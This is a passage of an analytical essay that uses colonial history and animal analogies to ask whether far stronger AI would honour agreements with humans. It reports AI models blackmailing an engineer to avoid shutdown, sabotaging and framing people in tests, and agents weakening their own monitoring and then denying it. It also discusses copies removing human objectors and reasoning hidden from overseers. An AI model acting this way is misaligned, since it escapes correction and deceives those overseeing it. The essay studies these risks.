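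Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur declared martial law in 1828. Two years later he sent more than 2,000 men across the settled districts in a long line to drive the Aboriginal people out. The men captured two. Arthur also backed George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher who travelled with Aboriginal guides and tried to persuade people to stop fighting. In August 1831, according to his own journal, Robinson told a leader named Mannalargenna that those who stopped attacking colonists could stay in their own districts. They would receive food and clothes, and a white man would live with them and protect them.

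That December Robinson reached the 26 remaining members of the Big River and Oyster Bay nations, whom the colonists feared most. The group walked to Hobart to meet Arthur, who shipped them to the islands of Bass Strait within two weeks. Robinson then removed the peoples of the west coast, some at gunpoint, although they had taken little part in the war. Disease killed most of the roughly 200 exiles on Flinders Island, including Mannalargenna. In 1847 the government moved the last 47 to Oyster Cove, near Hobart.

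A year earlier, eight of the exiles had petitioned Queen Victoria. They wrote that they had given up their country freely, under "an agreement which we have not lost from our minds since", and that they had kept their side of it. The historian Henry Reynolds, in *Fate of a Free People* (1995), argues that the government broke a spoken treaty. Nobody signed a text, and Robinson probably did not tell every group the same thing. But at the end of the war the colonists did find people to negotiate with, contrary to Assadi's claim, so Tasmania bears on what happens to agreements.

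Even across this gap, the weaker side had some bargaining power. A few dozen Tasmanian fighters with spears could make farms unsafe, which was enough to win them an offer. They lost that power when they left for an island, where they could do nothing to enforce the offer. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says that insurgents often hurt much stronger opponents. Filan adds that the more valuable things AIs own, the more there is for humans to destroy, unless AIs are also much better at guarding them.

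Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, although many books later stated that they had died out in 1876 with Truganini, one of Robinson's guides. Fanny Cochrane Smith, born on Flinders Island, lived until 1905 and had many descendants. Other families descend from Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on the Bass Strait islands. In 1995 the state returned twelve sites, including Oyster Cove. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census.

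### What the stronger side needs

Most conquerors needed the people they conquered. The Spanish in Mexico relied on local allies and labourers, and the East India Company depended on Indian soldiers and taxpayers. The Tasmanian colonists were an exception because convicts did much of their work. But the sealers relied on Aboriginal women's skill at hunting seals and seabirds, and had abducted or traded for many of these women. Much of the Aboriginal community survived on the sealers' islands.

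The history of horses illustrates a weakness in the argument from comparative advantage. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the standard model of trade, in which both sides do better than they would alone, assumes that each side owns itself and can refuse to trade. A useful party without these rights may survive, but on whatever terms the other side chooses. Horses never had these rights. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them.

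AI systems still need people to build chips, run power stations and repair machines, but they may not need people for as long as past conquerors did. The Dutch had to ship enslaved workers to the Banda Islands to replace the people they had killed, whereas an AI that learns a job can make as many copies of itself as it has computers to run them on. This difference matters less for physical work than for thinking, because robots and factories still take time to build.

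### Relatives and objectors

Conquerors also had children with the conquered. Moctezuma's descendants married into the Spanish nobility, which gave some powerful Spaniards a family interest in the descendants' property. AI and humans can't form such ties. However, Filan says he would count a digital emulation of a human brain as human, and such people might belong to both sides.

Nearly all the redress in the historical cases depended on people on the stronger side who objected to what their own government had done. Some people objected even in the Tasmanian case. In 1830 Sir George Murray, the minister for the colonies, warned Arthur that a policy of extinction would leave an "indelible stain" on the British government. But letters took about four months each way, and by the time officials in London could object to an event, Arthur had usually dealt with its consequences. People supervising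 a much faster AI could have the same trouble, because an AI working at fifty times human speed would do a year's work in about a week.

Copying might also remove the objectors. Suppose a seizure needs 100 officials, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to take part. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 1 in 38,000. If all 100 are copies of one AI and decide identically, it is 90 per cent. Real copies would receive different instructions and see different things, so the true figure would lie in between. Copying helps humans in one respect, because it makes it less likely that any AI steals. Filan's 200 independent AIs had a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one thief. Identical copies would have only a 0.5 per cent chance, the same as a single AI, though if one stole, all 200 would.

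*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists advantages that could take AI beyond human ability, including running many copies in parallel and communicating quickly. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, argues that if AIs came to trust one another by inspecting each other's minds, humans could not take part, because they couldn't tell a sound design from one built to cheat them.

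Inspection could also help humans, at least for now. Developers can record everything a model learned from and examine every one of its artificial neurons, though they understand only part of what they see. The princes of India had no such way to inspect Lord Dalhousie's mind, and they would have learned a great deal from even a partial reading of a new governor-general's intentions.

### Ants, hens and mice

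The gap between people and animals may be closer to the gap people fear between AI and humans. A common reply to the hope that powerful AI would trade with us is that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, answers that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning inside pipes, and that we can't get most of it by force. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. Grace guesses that they would work for $5 and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs more cheaply than a human cleaner. In Grace's view, we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. AI wouldn't face this obstacle because it can talk to us.

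Being able to talk would let ants negotiate with people, but people would have reason to hire them only if they kept their bargains and did the job more cheaply than any machine, or than ants bred to eat less. Some people in Africa have something like a bargain with honeyguides, wild birds that they call to for help finding bees' nests. The birds lead them to a nest and eat the wax once people have opened it. The custom has declined where people can buy sugar or keep their own hives, although the birds can communicate as well as ever.

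Grace accepts that AI may eventually do everything people can, though perhaps long after it has become powerful. Even a creature with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way and save the stronger side the trouble of killing it. Such an agreement is worth something, but it is close to the bargain the Tasmanians got, since they could speak to Robinson and he wanted them to leave.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* disputes Assadi's claim that AIs who robbed humans would alarm one another, pointing to how humans treat other animals. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he is a thief who will rob them next. But hens have never owned anything under the farmer's law, whereas humans could hold shares in the same companies as AIs, listed in the same registers. A thief would then have to tamper with records that AIs also relied on, which would make robbery harder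 but not impossible.

The supplement also describes a hypothetical city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. It predicts that humans would soon hold nearly all the power. People do sometimes hold property for animals. When the hotel owner Leona Helmsley died in 2007, she left $12 million in trust for her dog, and a judge cut it to $2 million. The dog kept that much because some people cared about it and a court enforced the trust, but it had no say in the amount.

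### A stronger party built by the weaker one

Humans are designing AI, whereas no animal or conquered people designed the minds of those who came to rule them. Humans are also training AI on their own writing and introducing it to a world in which they own almost everything. They can also decide how far AI should act as an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It could check other AIs' plans and block harmful ones. If it worked, humans would have an enforcer with no motive to take their property.

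Starting out under the weaker side's laws does less by itself to keep a party to its agreements once it becomes stronger. The East India Company began by trading with the Mughal emperor's permission, and it later stopped paying him while keeping the revenue he had granted. But the Mughals did not educate the Company's officials, whereas people do train AI systems. Raising children is a closer parallel, since children become stronger than their parents and usually go on feeding them.

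*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) uses a single economic model for raising children, socialising employees and training AI. A trainer picks some situations and prescribes what the agent must do in them. The agent then adjusts its preferences, weighing its old ones against the new, and acts on the result in situations it wasn't trained on. Because its old preferences still count, the best training usually overshoots the behaviour the trainer wants. For instance, to raise someone who keeps a promise when it means losing 10, you might make them practise keeping promises when it means losing 15.

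In the model, a trainer benefits from an agent whose preferences are easy to change if the trainer knows what preferences the agent could end up with, and full agreement with the trainer is among them. Otherwise this flexibility can do harm, and a sufficiently pessimistic trainer may do best not to train the agent at all. Developers have less reason than parents to assume that full agreement is possible, because parents raise children whose minds resemble their own.

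### How current AI systems behave

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run the most detailed experiments on whether good conduct carries over. Its earlier models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often each copy blackmailed someone, committed sabotage or framed someone for a crime. They counted the training material in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

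| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging because giving advice about a dilemma is quite different from facing one. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test did little to improve behaviour outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, was trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved much more often than its successors in situations very different from its training.

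Fixes can also carry over to somewhat larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, including deception. The best methods worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, the study covered only faults that someone had already found and learned to measure.

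Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic, and reports that alignment training often changes a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts. Models also sometimes break rules in ordinary work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), two agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one then falsely denied doing so. British officials similarly stretched the Nizam's treaty when they turned a wartime duty into a permanent army. However, the officials knew why they wanted that army, whereas OpenAI has not yet found a satisfying explanation for its agents' behaviour.

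This evidence is about whether models follow rules and avoid harm under pressure. None of it addresses the related question of whether they keep a promise to a partner who has since lost its power, which is harder to test.

### Why stronger systems may behave differently

Today's models are still the weaker party because developers can retrain them or switch them off. Their good conduct is therefore as ambiguous as the king's rent payments were while the republic still had its fleet. Suppose a developer has built either a model that values keeping its word or one that keeps it only while people can punish a breach, and doesn't know which. If both would behave perfectly under supervision, even a thousand good results would not change the odds of which one it built. A decisive test would have to convince the model that it could take everything and get away with it, and nobody can safely create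 that situation for real.

A fictional test works only if the model doesn't recognise it. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have read about it, but later models may have. Lindsey also warns that developers may learn less from a model's written reasoning as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Examining a model's internal activity might distinguish the two kinds of model in the example above, and Lindsey's team is working on methods for doing so.

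Kutasov and colleagues have seen no sign that their methods stop working as models improve, but they tested mainly small and medium-sized models and say the methods could become less effective. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

The AI that makes a promise may also not be the one that has to keep it. Dalhousie had not made the Company's promise to Satara's "heirs and successors", which was almost thirty years old when he annexed the state. Developers replace their models within months, and each new model will keep its predecessor's commitments only if its training, or someone able to enforce them, gives it a reason to.
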